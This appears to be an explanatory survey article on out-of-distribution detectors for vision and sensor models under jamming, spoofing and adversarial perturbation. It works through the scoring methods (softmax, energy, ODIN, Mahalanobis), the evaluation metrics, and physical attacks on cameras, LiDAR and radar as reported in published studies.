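# Out-of-distribution detection on jammed, spoofed and adversarially perturbed sensor inputs

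## What is an out-of-distribution detector asked to do here?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is a family of methods for recognising when a machine-learning model has received an input unlike its training data. A detector scores each input and flags it if the score is too low. The downstream system can then ignore the model's output, slow down or hand control to a person. Engineers want such monitors in cars, aircraft and robots because vision models make more mistakes on unfamiliar images and often assign high confidence to those mistakes. Most of the research considers inputs that are unfamiliar by accident, because of fog, a new kind of object or dirt on the lens, but an adversary can also make inputs unfamiliar on purpose.

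In *Understanding Impacts of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Object Detection*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) put a camera on a bridge over a road and took 94 pairs of photographs, one clean and the other taken while electromagnetic interference disturbed the link between the camera and its processor. The interference left bands of false colour across the frame. YOLOv8, a widely used model that draws boxes around objects and labels them, reported 34 nonexistent trucks in the disturbed frames. A monitor placed between this model and a vehicle's brakes would receive a frame with odd coloured bands and the label "truck", and would have to pass the label on or withhold it.

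An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is asked here to flag a model's wrong outputs when an adversary has jammed a sensor (drowned out the real signal), spoofed it (made it report something plausible but untrue) or perturbed its data (changed values to alter the model's output). Detectors that score the classifier's confidence often rank attacked inputs as more normal than untouched ones, while detectors that score closeness to the training data catch some attacks and miss others. An adversary who also targets the detector can often make an attacked input score as more normal, so the absence of a flag is weak evidence that an output is right.

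### From image to flag

A classifier assigns an image to one of a fixed list of classes. In a neural network, the early layers turn the pixels into a long vector of numbers, the features, which summarise the image in ways that helped separate the classes during training. The last layer turns the features into one number per class, the logits. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total.

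Suppose a network with three classes, car, truck and bus, produces logits of 2, 4 and 1 for a picture. The exponentials are 7.4, 54.6 and 2.7, and the softmax probabilities are about 0.11, 0.84 and 0.04, so the output is "truck". The probabilities sum to one whatever the picture shows, so the network would also divide a total probability of one among car, truck and bus for a photograph of a dog.

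An OOD detector computes a score *s(x)* for each input *x* and compares it with a threshold τ. If *s(x)* ≥ τ, it accepts the input as in-distribution (ID), meaning drawn from the same distribution as the training data. Otherwise, it flags the input. The simplest score is the largest softmax probability, here 0.84, so the detector would accept this input at a threshold of 0.70 and flag it at 0.90. Confidence-based detectors like this one compute the score from the logits or softmax probabilities, while density-based detectors score how close the input or its features lie to the training data. Both kinds are usually post-hoc, meaning engineers can attach them to a trained classifier without retraining it.

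In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that feature distance shows whether the network represents an input in an atypical way, while low confidence shows uncertainty about which known label fits. Neither score measures whether the input came from another distribution, which is what people want to know. In their example, a network trained only to tell cars from trucks may confidently label a dog as a truck if the dog shares some of the features that separate trucks from cars.

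### New objects and new appearances

The dog is a case of semantic shift because its class was absent from training. Under covariate shift, the class is familiar but its appearance has changed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night. In the notation of *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023), covariate shift changes the distribution of images, P(*x*), but not the relation between image and label, P(*y*|*x*).

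Interference with a camera mostly produces covariate shift, since a truck behind a coloured band is still a truck. According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), OOD researchers mainly try to detect semantic shift, such as new classes, and expect the classifier to handle changes in appearance. A detector can therefore do very well in published tests on unseen classes without having been tested on damaged images of known ones. It may still react to the damage. Yang and colleagues found that, among images at similar visual distances from the training set, modern detectors responded more strongly to a change of style than to a new class.

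### Unusual, tampered with, or wrong

A single out-of-distribution (OOD) flag often has to indicate three different things: that the input is unusual, that somebody has tampered with it, or that the output is wrong. Hodge and colleagues list anomalous inputs, model uncertainty and unsafe outputs together as things that OOD detection should identify. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), guidance from the European aviation regulator EASA separates monitoring of the input, the output and the model's internal representation of the situation. Neither scheme has a separate category for tampering.

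The three answers lead to different results in practice. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) doubled the brightness of photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. The classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, so a detector that flagged every brightened picture would have discarded about four correct labels for each error it stopped. Yang and colleagues found the same problem with one picture of an ostrich. Zooming in left the label unchanged but lowered the picture's rank by 38.4% and 39.6% on the scores of two recent detectors.

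An ordinary-looking input can also produce a wrong output without any adversary. In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested ResNet-50, a common classifier, on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. It labelled 76.19% of the unmodified test images correctly. The images it mislabelled are still in-distribution by the usual convention, so a flawless OOD detector accepts them.

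Guérin and colleagues measured how much this matters by simulating a perfect OOD detector, which flagged every image from outside the ordinary test set and no others. In 18 runs where the unusual images all belonged to new classes, the median run still let through more than 7% of the classifier's errors. The share was larger for altered images of known classes. The figure depends on the proportion of ordinary to unusual images, but better OOD detection cannot eliminate these missed errors, because the simulated detector was already perfect.

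Tampering may do no harm. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, Co-DETR, a transformer-based model for the same task as YOLOv8, processed the same 94 disturbed frames. The interference changed its results in five of them (5.32%), against 59.57% for YOLOv8. A perfect tamper alarm on Co-DETR would have withheld 89 frames whose results the attack had not altered. The 5.32% probably understates Co-DETR's vulnerability, since the team had first tuned both models on clean photographs from the test scenes; without that tuning, the figure was 41.5%. Even so, a monitor that examines only the image is limited because it gives a frame the same score whichever model is running, and for many of these frames the right decision was different for the two models.

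A dedicated tamper detector shows how separate the second question is. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the covered pixels that many image sensors already have for calibration. Light never reaches these pixels, so an abnormal value in them points to interference, whatever the scene looks like. In its best laboratory result, the method could be set to miss about 2.7% of attacks while raising false alarms on 2.7% of clean frames. The covered pixels carry no information about whether there is a truck on the road, and they would not register a misleading pattern painted on a real one.

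For safety, the third question is the one that matters. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) defines a good monitor as one that rejects incorrect predictions and accepts correct ones, whether or not the input is OOD. Guérin and colleagues call the inputs that a model gets wrong "out-of-model-scope". Attacked sensors require a broader definition of unreliable output, one that includes both wrong outputs and those that are right only by chance. For example, if jamming has hidden the road, the answer "no truck" may be correct but should not be trusted.

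### Scoring the detector

Nearly all the experiments report AUROC and FPR95. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability, in percent, that a random ID input scores above a random input that should be flagged. Among inputs that should be flagged, FPR95 is the share the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. The benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) notes that AUROC needs no threshold, while FPR95 describes the detector at a single threshold.

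Ten inputs are enough to show how AUROC and FPR95 are calculated. Five ordinary inputs score 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.60, and five that the detector should flag score 0.88, 0.70, 0.55, 0.40 and 0.30. AUROC compares each ordinary input with each bad one, which makes 25 pairs. The bad input at 0.88 scores below two of the ordinary inputs, the one at 0.70 scores below four, and the other three score below all five. That makes 21 correctly ordered pairs out of 25, an AUROC of 84%. For FPR95, the threshold must accept at least 95% of the ordinary inputs. With only five, it has to accept them all, so the threshold is 0.60. Two of the five bad inputs score above it, so FPR95 is 40%.

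If an attack then raises the bad inputs' scores to 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.82, only three pairs remain in the right order, and AUROC drops to 12. All five bad inputs pass the threshold. An AUROC of 50 means the score ranks inputs no better than chance, and below 50, bad inputs tend to look more normal than good ones.

At the usual threshold, an inverted detector is worse than none, because it still lets the bad outputs through and also discards about one ordinary output in twenty. AUROC alone does not determine what happens at a single threshold, so it helps to have FPR95 as well. Lorenz and colleagues report both for attacked ImageNet photographs and ResNet-50. With the largest softmax probability as the score, AUROC was 4.08 and FPR95 was 100%, so the detector flagged none of the attacked images while rejecting 5% of the clean ones. Reversing the score would be a poor remedy, because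 the reversed detector would accept the uncertain inputs that the original was meant to reject, and a defender rarely knows when an attack has begun.

Both figures also depend on what the experimenter decides "should be flagged". Recent detectors have often beaten the plain softmax score on standard benchmarks when the targets are new classes. But Yang and colleagues write that the studies agree no modern detector beats that baseline when the targets are the classifier's mistakes. A high AUROC is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of the three questions the experiment tested.

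### Perturbations chosen by an adversary

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input that somebody has chosen, usually by optimisation, to alter a model's output. *Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2024) writes the altered input as *x′* = *x* + δ, where the size of δ is at most ε, the perturbation budget, and the classifier's output for *x′* differs from its output for *x*. With ε = 8/255, no pixel may change by more than 8 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, or about 3% of the range, and people seldom notice the difference. The coloured bands on the bridge photographs are not subject to any such limit.

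Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard method for finding these perturbations. It repeatedly nudges the pixels in the direction that increases the classifier's error, and after each step it trims any change that exceeds the budget. In Lorenz and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, PGD with a budget of 4/255 succeeded against ResNet-50 on 99.97% of images. A weaker, single-step method succeeded on only 59.21% of images against their CIFAR-10 classifier, despite a larger budget of 8/255, so the tampering did no harm in the other two-fifths of cases.

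In a white-box attack, the adversary knows the whole network, including its weights, and can calculate how each pixel affects the output. A black-box adversary may only be able to submit inputs and observe the results. This lack of access offers limited protection, because attacks can work without it. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) made this point and showed that many altered images still misled a classifier after being photographed with a phone camera.

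Researchers disagree about whether such inputs are OOD at all. Karunanayake and colleagues classify them as covariate shift. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) classifies them as in-distribution errors and assigns them to monitors that examine the model's internal states or outputs. Under the second scheme, an OOD monitor that accepts an attacked photograph has not failed, because it is only meant to compare the input with the training data. However, many detectors labelled OOD use the model's features or outputs. Dario and colleagues would reclassify these as monitors of the model and judge them by the errors they catch.

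The adversary's target matters as much as the label. A classifier-only attack is optimised only to change the classifier's output, so any effect on the detector's score is a side effect. A detector-aware attack also optimises the detector's score, either to make the detector accept inputs it should flag (a hiding attack) or to make it flag inputs it should accept (a false-alarm attack). False alarms can take a working model out of service even when the classifier labels every input correctly.

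## What do jamming, spoofing and deliberate perturbation do to the data?

A vision model receives an array of numbers produced by optics, electronics and software, and an adversary can interfere at any of these stages. A detector can react to the interference only through its effect on the data that the detector reads.

### From the scene to the array

In a camera, light passes through a lens and a mosaic of colour filters onto a grid of light-sensitive elements. The sensor turns their readings into digital values, often one line of the picture at a time. An image signal processor then fills in the missing colours, lowers the number of brightness levels and may shrink or compress the picture. Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, divide this path into four layers: the physical world, the sensor, data preparation and the application that uses the image. (SoK stands for "systematisation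 of knowledge", a common title for surveys in computer security.)

LiDAR fires laser pulses and times their echoes. Light covers the distance twice, so an object at distance *d* returns an echo after *t* = 2*d*/*c*, where *c* is the speed of light. An echo after 200 nanoseconds means an object 30 metres away. For each direction, the sensor first holds a full waveform, which shows how strong the returning light was at each moment. Processing then picks out a peak and discards the rest, as Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026) explain in *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks*. The output is a point cloud. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) describes each point as a location plus the intensity of the captured echo.

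Automotive radar transmits radio waves of steadily changing frequency and compares each echo with the outgoing signal. A Fourier transform of the result gives the distance and speed of whatever reflected the wave. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) lists the forms in which models receive this data, including maps of distance against speed and point clouds coarser than LiDAR's.

Stickers, printed patterns and projected images change the physical scene, which the camera then records accurately. Dazzling light, sound and electromagnetic interference act on the sensor itself. At the data-preparation layer, a picture can show one thing at full size and another after the processor shrinks it, so a monitor that inspects the full-size version would be checking a different image from the one the model receives. PGD perturbations usually go directly into the finished array, at the application layer.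 Kühr and colleagues judged that attacks on the last two layers generally do more damage but are often less feasible, because the adversary may first have to break into the vehicle's software.

An attacker can spoof a sensor from outside without breaking into the system. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) points out that false laser pulses arrive through the same physical channel as real echoes and leave the digital processing and transmission alone. A check for data altered between the sensor and the computer would therefore not detect the spoofing.

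### What the sensors deliver

Strong light saturates a camera. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) write this in *SoK* as *f*(*x*) = *c* for every input *x* above the sensor's limit. If the limit corresponds to a pixel value of 255, a surface at the limit and one ten times brighter are both recorded as 255, and no later processing can distinguish them. Weaker light that varies over time can leave stripes if the sensor reads line by line, because each line is recorded at a slightly different moment.

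An attack on a motion sensor can blur a camera's image. *SoK* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in which false motion readings make the vehicle compensate for movement that never happened. This blurs the image and causes the model to mislabel an object in it, although nobody has touched the camera or the scene.

Attacks on LiDAR can add or remove points. According to *SLAMSpoof* (2025), early attacks injected a few hundred false points, while a later one compromised 99% of the points within an 83° sector, about 7,000 in all. The strongest removal attack erased almost all the genuine points across 80°. Added points can form a car that is not there. *You Can't See Me* (2022) found that a driving system overlooks a real obstacle once enough of its points are removed.

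Jamming on a larger scale replaces the scene with noise. Yoshida and colleagues describe a jammed point cloud as nearly random, with no structure left from which to recover the scene. They also say that false points can't be statistically distinguished from genuine ones using the point cloud alone. These statements are consistent if the first is about the whole cloud and the second is about individual points. In that case, a detector might well detect that the scan looks like noise without being able to identify which points to discard.

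The discarded waveform contains evidence of an attack that a detector reading only the point cloud cannot use. An attacker's beam is wider than the sensor, so every receiver active at that moment picks up the same pattern of pulses, while genuine echoes vary with the objects that reflect them. Yoshida and colleagues trained a network on simulated waveforms to separate the attacker's pulses from genuine echoes. In tests with a real LiDAR, the network reconstructed 92% of the vehicles that jamming had hidden in static scenes and 73% while driving.

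*Overview of Sensing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Technologies* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports the same division for radar. Jamming lowers the signal-to-noise ratio until real echoes disappear, whereas spoofing makes the radar detect a nonexistent vehicle or measure the wrong distance to a real one. In one experiment the paper cites, researchers made the radar of a Tesla Model S detect a ghost vehicle.

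### Three effects on the data

For detection, the physical cause of an altered input matters less than where the input falls relative to the training data. The same sensor can produce three quite different kinds of data.

| Sensor | Large change | Plausible false content | Small directed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | White-out, stripes, coloured bands, heavy blur | A projected or displayed object | Pixel changes within a perturbation budget |
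| LiDAR | Near-random points in place of the scene | Points in the shape of a car | A few extra points that change a model's output |
| Radar | Noise that buries the echoes | A ghost vehicle, or a real one at a false distance | Small patches on an object that alter its echo |

Crude jamming produces large changes in the data, such as white frames or random point clouds. Few training sets contain these, so a detector has a large difference to pick up. Xu and colleagues left jamming out of their survey partly because it is "generally not stealthy and easy to detect", and Li, Zhou and colleagues explain that the sensor stops receiving any information. Both remarks fit a complete outage better than a partial one, and neither comes from a test of OOD detectors.

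Spoofing produces plausible data. Xiao and colleagues leave LiDAR spoofing out of their catalogue of hardware weaknesses because the spoofed pulses are the kind of signal the sensor is built to receive. If a forged car yielded exactly the points a real car would, the scan would be in-distribution and even a flawless OOD detector would accept it. The detector can only flag flaws in the forgery, such as too few points or an impossible shadow, and a better forgery has fewer of them. A second sensor or the raw waveform might still expose the forgery.

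Adversarial perturbation makes small, directed changes to the input. How these changes affect a detector's score depends on whether the score is computed from pixels, features or logits.

Several attacks fall between these kinds. For example, the removal attack that clears an 80° sector leaves 78% of a full-circle LiDAR scan unchanged, but the one car ahead may be in the missing part. A score that summarises the whole scan could be close to normal, and an empty sector also looks much like an open road. Yoshida and colleagues, who discuss the same family of attacks, describe random false points replacing the genuine ones, so the sector may contain noise instead of being empty. The danger to the driver is similar in both cases, but noise gives a detector more evidence of an attack.

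Patches are another mixed case. Suppose a sticker covers 50 by 50 pixels of a 224 by 224 picture, about 5% of the area. Even if every pixel under the sticker changes by the full brightness range, the average change over the picture is 5%. A perturbation limited to 8/255 of that range per pixel can change every pixel by about 3%. The averages are close, but a person would spot the sticker at once and probably miss the perturbation.

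### Precision, continuity and intensity

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) present the most detailed scheme for comparing such attacks in *SoK*. They analysed 121 papers on attacks and defences for cars, ground robots and drones. For each attack, they drew a graph linking the interference to the errors it causes in the vehicle's components, and those errors to a physical result such as a collision. They labelled the errors with several attributes, three of which are directly relevant to detection.

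Precision is how well the adversary controls the error. It is low if the error is uncontrolled, medium if the adversary can aim it but with considerable uncertainty, and high if the control is reliable. Continuity is how long the error lasts, from a single frame (low) to every frame (high). Intensity is the size of the deviation. It is high if the deviation exceeds what ordinary faults typically produce, and low if the deviation is "not observable or indistinguishable from benign faults".

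That last definition compares attacks with ordinary faults, not with the training data, so it only comes close to describing an attack that no monitor could catch. For example, a smear of dirt on the lens is a benign fault, but it may be missing from the training set. A monitor could then flag a low-intensity attack that imitates the smear, along with every real smear.

The labels are also rough. Two experts assigned them by reading the papers and resolving their disagreements, and the team says it does not treat stealthiness systematically. Fifteen security researchers reviewed the graphs and mostly found them correct, but only 53% approved of how the graphs handle uncertainty. The labels are more useful for identifying what an attack needs to work than for predicting a detector's score.

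### What holds an attacker back

The most common difficulty for attackers is low precision. Weather, lighting, sensor noise and objects in the way all change what the sensor records, and an outsider rarely knows the exact model or hardware. Zhang, Luo and colleagues doubt one published attack for this reason. It distorts a LiDAR point cloud by falsifying the GPS position that the car uses to correct for its own motion, but calculating the attack requires the victim's own LiDAR data, which a remote adversary is unlikely to have.

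Many attacks also have to last, because tracking software follows objects from frame to frame and tolerates an occasional miss. Hiding a car in one frame therefore seldom matters. Under the survey's rules, an attack that works on fewer than 90% of frames can be rated no higher than medium for continuity. Even an attack that works on 90% of frames would succeed on six in a row only about 53% of the time if the frames were independent. Sustained interference also gives a detector several chances to notice it, but neighbouring frames look alike, so a detector that misses one may well miss the next.

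An error must usually appear close to the vehicle to cause hard braking or a crash, but a nearby object is harder to fake or hide because it fills more pixels and returns more LiDAR points. Zhang, Luo and colleagues conclude that spoofing an object within 5 metres remains difficult against modern LiDAR and robust models. Radar measures the angle from which a signal arrives, so according to Li, Zhou and colleagues, a spoofer generally has to be in the victim's own lane to avoid discovery.

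Some attacks are still a threat despite these limits. Kühr and colleagues rated six of 15 attacks on camera sensors as high-risk, and four of those six needed no inside knowledge of the target. They rated five others as low-risk, all with a range under one metre. Much of the evidence for and against the threat comes from simulation or from tests with a stationary attacker and sensor, which leave out the difficulty of aiming at a moving car.

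### Why a fooled component need not mean a crash

A car with both a camera and a LiDAR can still detect an obstacle that an attack has removed from one sensor's data. How much this helps depends on how the system combines the two. In late fusion, as Khan and colleagues describe it, each sensor has its own model and the system matches their results, for example by checking whether a LiDAR box overlaps a camera box. If the system accepts only objects that both sensors detect, it rejects a fake object that appears only in the LiDAR data, but it also loses a real car that an attack has removed from that data. If it accepts objects that either sensor detects, it keeps the real car but also accepts the fake object.

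Zhang, Luo and colleagues counted 59 published attacks on object detection or localisation, and researchers had tested only four of them against sensor fusion. The success rates of the other 55 therefore apply to a component and may overstate the danger to a vehicle that uses fusion.

Other parts of the system absorb errors too. Xiao and colleagues note that the feedback loops in flight controllers cancel most rapid oscillations in a disturbed gyroscope's readings. Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, smooths the paths of other vehicles before predicting their movement and may make no prediction for one that is hardly moving. A published attack that makes a parked car seem about to pull out would fail against Apollo, because it would not predict the parked car's movement. An OOD flag on the LiDAR data could then be correct about the model's output and still stop the vehicle unnecessarily.

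Errors can also grow as the system processes sensor data. When a car's LiDAR and motion sensors are both uncertain, sensor fusion can let a false GPS position dominate the estimate of where the car is. In a demonstration on recorded driving data, Zhang, Luo and colleagues changed the label of a nearby car to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker dropped the car and started a new track for the motorcycle, with too little history to predict its path. The team presents this as a proof of concept, and its success depends on the tracker used.

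In another demonstration, a one-second delay in the LiDAR stream made a combined camera and LiDAR model miss a vehicle 10 metres ahead. The scans were genuine but late, so a detector that scored each scan by itself would have had nothing unusual to flag.

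## How do the detectors score an input?

Most detectors score one frame at a time from values the classifier has already computed, though some density-based detectors fit a separate model to the pixels. Each score relies on an assumption about how familiar inputs differ from unfamiliar ones. A high score still means in-distribution, so some formulas here have the opposite sign from those in the original papers.

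### Confidence from the logits

The maximum softmax probability is *s*(*x*) = max*ₖ* exp(*zₖ*) / Σ*ⱼ* exp(*zⱼ*), where *zₖ* is the logit of class *k*. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, on the premise that networks tend to give correctly classified inputs a higher top probability than misclassified or unfamiliar ones. Because only the ranking matters, the score can work even when it greatly overstates confidence. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average top probability was 91%, but the AUROC was still 90% because real digits usually scored even higher.

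Suppose a three-class network gives a clean photograph the logits (8, 1, 0), so the top probability is 0.999. Adding noise changes the logits to (2, 1.5, 1) and lowers the top probability to 0.51. Any threshold between these two values separates the clean photograph from the noisy one.

Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, because adding 10 to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. The energy score, *s*(*x*) = log Σ*ⱼ* exp(*zⱼ*), keeps that level. It is 8.00 for the clean photograph and 2.68 for the noisy one. (Researchers usually call the negative of this number the energy.) *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) compares a CIFAR-10 photograph with a picture of a house number, which was unfamiliar to the network. The top softmax probabilities were 1.0 and 0.99, but the energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

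Energy equals the top logit minus the logarithm of the top probability. For the noisy photograph, that is 2 + 0.68 = 2.68. With three classes the added term is never more than 1.10, so energy mostly measures the size of the top logit. An input can therefore score high even when the network favors no class. Logits of (8, 8, 8) score 9.10, more than the clean photograph, although all three classes are equally probable. An attack that raises the logit of a wrong class would also raise the energy.

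Liu and colleagues argue that energy follows the probability density of the inputs because training raises it for ID data. But the standard training loss depends only on differences between logits, so adding a constant to all of an image's logits shifts its energy by that constant and leaves the loss unchanged. Only experiments can show whether familiar images end up with high energy. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, energy cut the average FPR95 over six unfamiliar datasets from 51.04% to 33.01%. The average AUROC rose by only about one point, and on photographs of textures it fell from 88.50 to 85.22.

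Some of the level may also come from the class rather than the input. According to *TriScore* (2026), a trained network can give certain classes systematically larger logits even when the evidence in the input is no stronger. The method subtracts each class's average logit, measured on ID data, before computing the energy, then combines the result with other signals.

### ODIN and the gap between logits

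*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduces ODIN, which modifies the softmax score in two ways. It first divides every logit by a temperature *T*, so the top probability becomes *S*(*x*; *T*) = max*ₖ* exp(*zₖ*/*T*) / Σ*ⱼ* exp(*zⱼ*/*T*). At *T* = 1,000, the clean photograph scores 0.3350 and the noisy one 0.3335. Both scores are close to one third, but the clean photograph still scores higher, so a threshold can separate the two.

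A high temperature stops the score from saturating. At *T* = 1, logits of (8, 1, 0) and (12, 1, 0) both give a top probability of almost exactly one. For a large *T* and *K* classes, the score is approximately (1/*K*) × (1 + (*z*max − *z*mean)/*T*), so it ranks inputs by how far the top logit is above the mean logit. That difference is 5 for (8, 1, 0) and 7.67 for (12, 1, 0).

ODIN also changes the image before scoring it, to *x̃* = *x* + ε sign(∇*ₓ* log *S*(*x*; *T*)), where the gradient ∇*ₓ* shows how the score responds to each pixel. Every pixel moves by ε in the direction that makes the network more confident in the label it already predicts. PGD takes similar steps to lower that confidence. For a small ε, log *S* rises by about ε times the sum of the absolute gradients, so it rises more for images with larger gradients. ODIN relies on this rise being larger for ID images than for unfamiliar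 ones.

ODIN reduced a DenseNet classifier's FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% when CIFAR-10 was the ID data and the unfamiliar images were crops from another photograph collection. On the same data, it reduced a Wide ResNet's FPR95 only from 38.9% to 23.4%. For each unfamiliar dataset, Liang and colleagues set aside 1,000 images to choose *T* and ε, although they report that the choice of tuning images mattered little. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) chooses ε without unfamiliar images. This matters for attacks because a defender can't collect samples of interference that nobody has used yet.

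*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) introduced LogitGap, which averages the gaps between the top logit and each of the others. The clean photograph scores (7 + 8)/2 = 7.5, the noisy one scores 0.75, and the equal logits (8, 8, 8) score zero. When there are many classes, the method keeps only the largest logits, because the logits of the least likely classes mostly add noise.

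The paper also proves that LogitGap accepts no more unfamiliar inputs than the softmax score does, but only if the softmax temperature exceeds 2(*K* − 1), where *K* is the number of classes. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the temperature must exceed 1,998. The proof therefore does not cover the ordinary softmax score, which uses a temperature of 1. The claim that LogitGap is better than that score depends on the paper's experiments.

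### High confidence far from the data

All these scores assume that confidence falls as inputs become less familiar, but most vision networks have no built-in mechanism to make it fall. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that in ReLU networks, a very common type, confidence eventually rises as inputs move further from the training data.

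A ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A network of ReLUs and linear layers divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every logit is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant. As an input is multiplied by a growing factor α, it eventually stays in one region, and from there each logit changes at a constant rate with α.

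Suppose the three logits are 2α, α and 0 in that last region. The top probability is 0.67 at α = 1, 0.993 at α = 5 and 0.99995 at α = 10, and it approaches one as the gap between the logits grows without limit. Hein and colleagues show that this happens for almost every starting input, provided that no two classes have identical weights within a region. Raising the temperature to *T* = 1,000 only means that α has to be a thousand times larger to produce the same probability. Energy does no better in this example, rising from 2.41 at α = 1 to 20.00 at α = 10.

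Real images have a maximum brightness, so α cannot grow forever and the theorem does not directly apply to them. It still shows that a ReLU network does not necessarily become unsure when an input is very different from its training data.

Other designs give low confidence far from the training data. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training examples. Far from all of these examples, the bumps shrink towards zero, so the logits do too, and each of *K* classes receives a probability close to 1/*K*. For ordinary networks, *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the output and proves that confidence in the original classes can no longer become arbitrarily high. In a ReLU network, the extra class eventually dominates as inputs move away from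 the training data. Hein and colleagues instead retrained the network to give uniform probabilities on noise images, including noise altered to produce high confidence.

Networks are also commonly overconfident on inputs of normal brightness. Li and colleagues tested 14 models trained on ImageNet and found that confidence-based scores, including softmax and energy, had an average FPR95 above 60%. On pictures of striped textures, the scores did about as well as guessing. Networks can be underconfident on ID images, too. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so more than one label is right and the network spreads its confidence among them. When the ID images were all of this kind, AUROC against images of new classes was only about 60.

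### Distance in feature space

Mahalanobis distance takes into account that some features vary widely among ordinary images and others hardly vary at all. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) average the features of each class *c* to obtain a centre μ*c*, then compute a single covariance matrix Σ, which describes how features spread around their class centres. For an input with features *h*, the score is *s*(*x*) = −min*c* (*h* − μ*c*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − μ*c*), the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest centre.

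For uncorrelated features, the squared Mahalanobis distance is the sum of each feature's squared deviation from its mean divided by its variance. If a wide feature has variance 4 and a narrow one has variance 0.01, a deviation of 1 adds 1/4 = 0.25 for the wide feature and 1/0.01 = 100 for the narrow one. Their standard deviations are 2 and 0.1, so a deviation of 1 is ordinary for the wide feature and extreme for the narrow one. Interference that moves the narrow feature even slightly would stand out, but an input can be badly wrong while staying within the usual range of both features.

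The method assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and that all classes share the same covariance. Lee and colleagues justify this by noting that, if it were true, the probability of each class would have exactly the form of a softmax classifier. The reverse does not hold, because a softmax classifier can also work well on features that are not Gaussian. They also found that assigning each image to the class with the nearest centre was about as accurate as using the softmax output. This is good evidence that the centres are in the right places, but weaker evidence about the rare values far from the centres, which a detector has to judge.

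The best-known results for the Mahalanobis score come from a version with several additions. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and pictures of house numbers as the unfamiliar images, FPR95 was 67.5% for the softmax score, 13.5% for ODIN and 45.5% for plain Mahalanobis distance. Lee and colleagues reduced the Mahalanobis figure to 3.6% by nudging each image to increase its score, much as ODIN does, and combining distances from several layers of the network. Two papers that report results for "Mahalanobis" may therefore have tested very different detectors.

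Plain Mahalanobis distance works poorly when unfamiliar images resemble the training data. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) studied a network trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data. Only the 120 feature directions with the largest variance separated the two datasets. The many remaining directions added similar amounts to every image's distance, which obscured the difference.

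The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts a background term, MD₀, from the squared distance to each class. MD₀ is the squared distance to a further Gaussian, fitted to all the training features regardless of class. If MD*ₖ* is the squared distance to class *k*, the score is *s*(*x*) = −min*ₖ* (MD*ₖ* − MD₀). The premise is that what the classes have in common is of little use in judging whether an input is familiar. The subtraction raised AUROC from 74.98 to 81.08.

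In the two-feature example, suppose the class centres differ only along the wide feature. The narrow feature then has a variance of 0.01 within each class and over the whole training set. A step of 1 along it adds 100 to both MD*ₖ* and MD₀, so the relative distance does not change. Ignoring such a step is sensible when the aim is to find new classes. It could be a handicap when interference shifts the features in a direction unrelated to class, because the plain distance would have flagged the shift.

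The benefit of the relative version also depends on the network. With a large pretrained Vision Transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, plain Mahalanobis distance detected CIFAR-10 images as out-of-distribution with an AUROC of 94.42, compared with 93.09 for the relative version. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) adjusts the covariance instead and reports improvements for both versions on unfamiliar images that resemble the training data.

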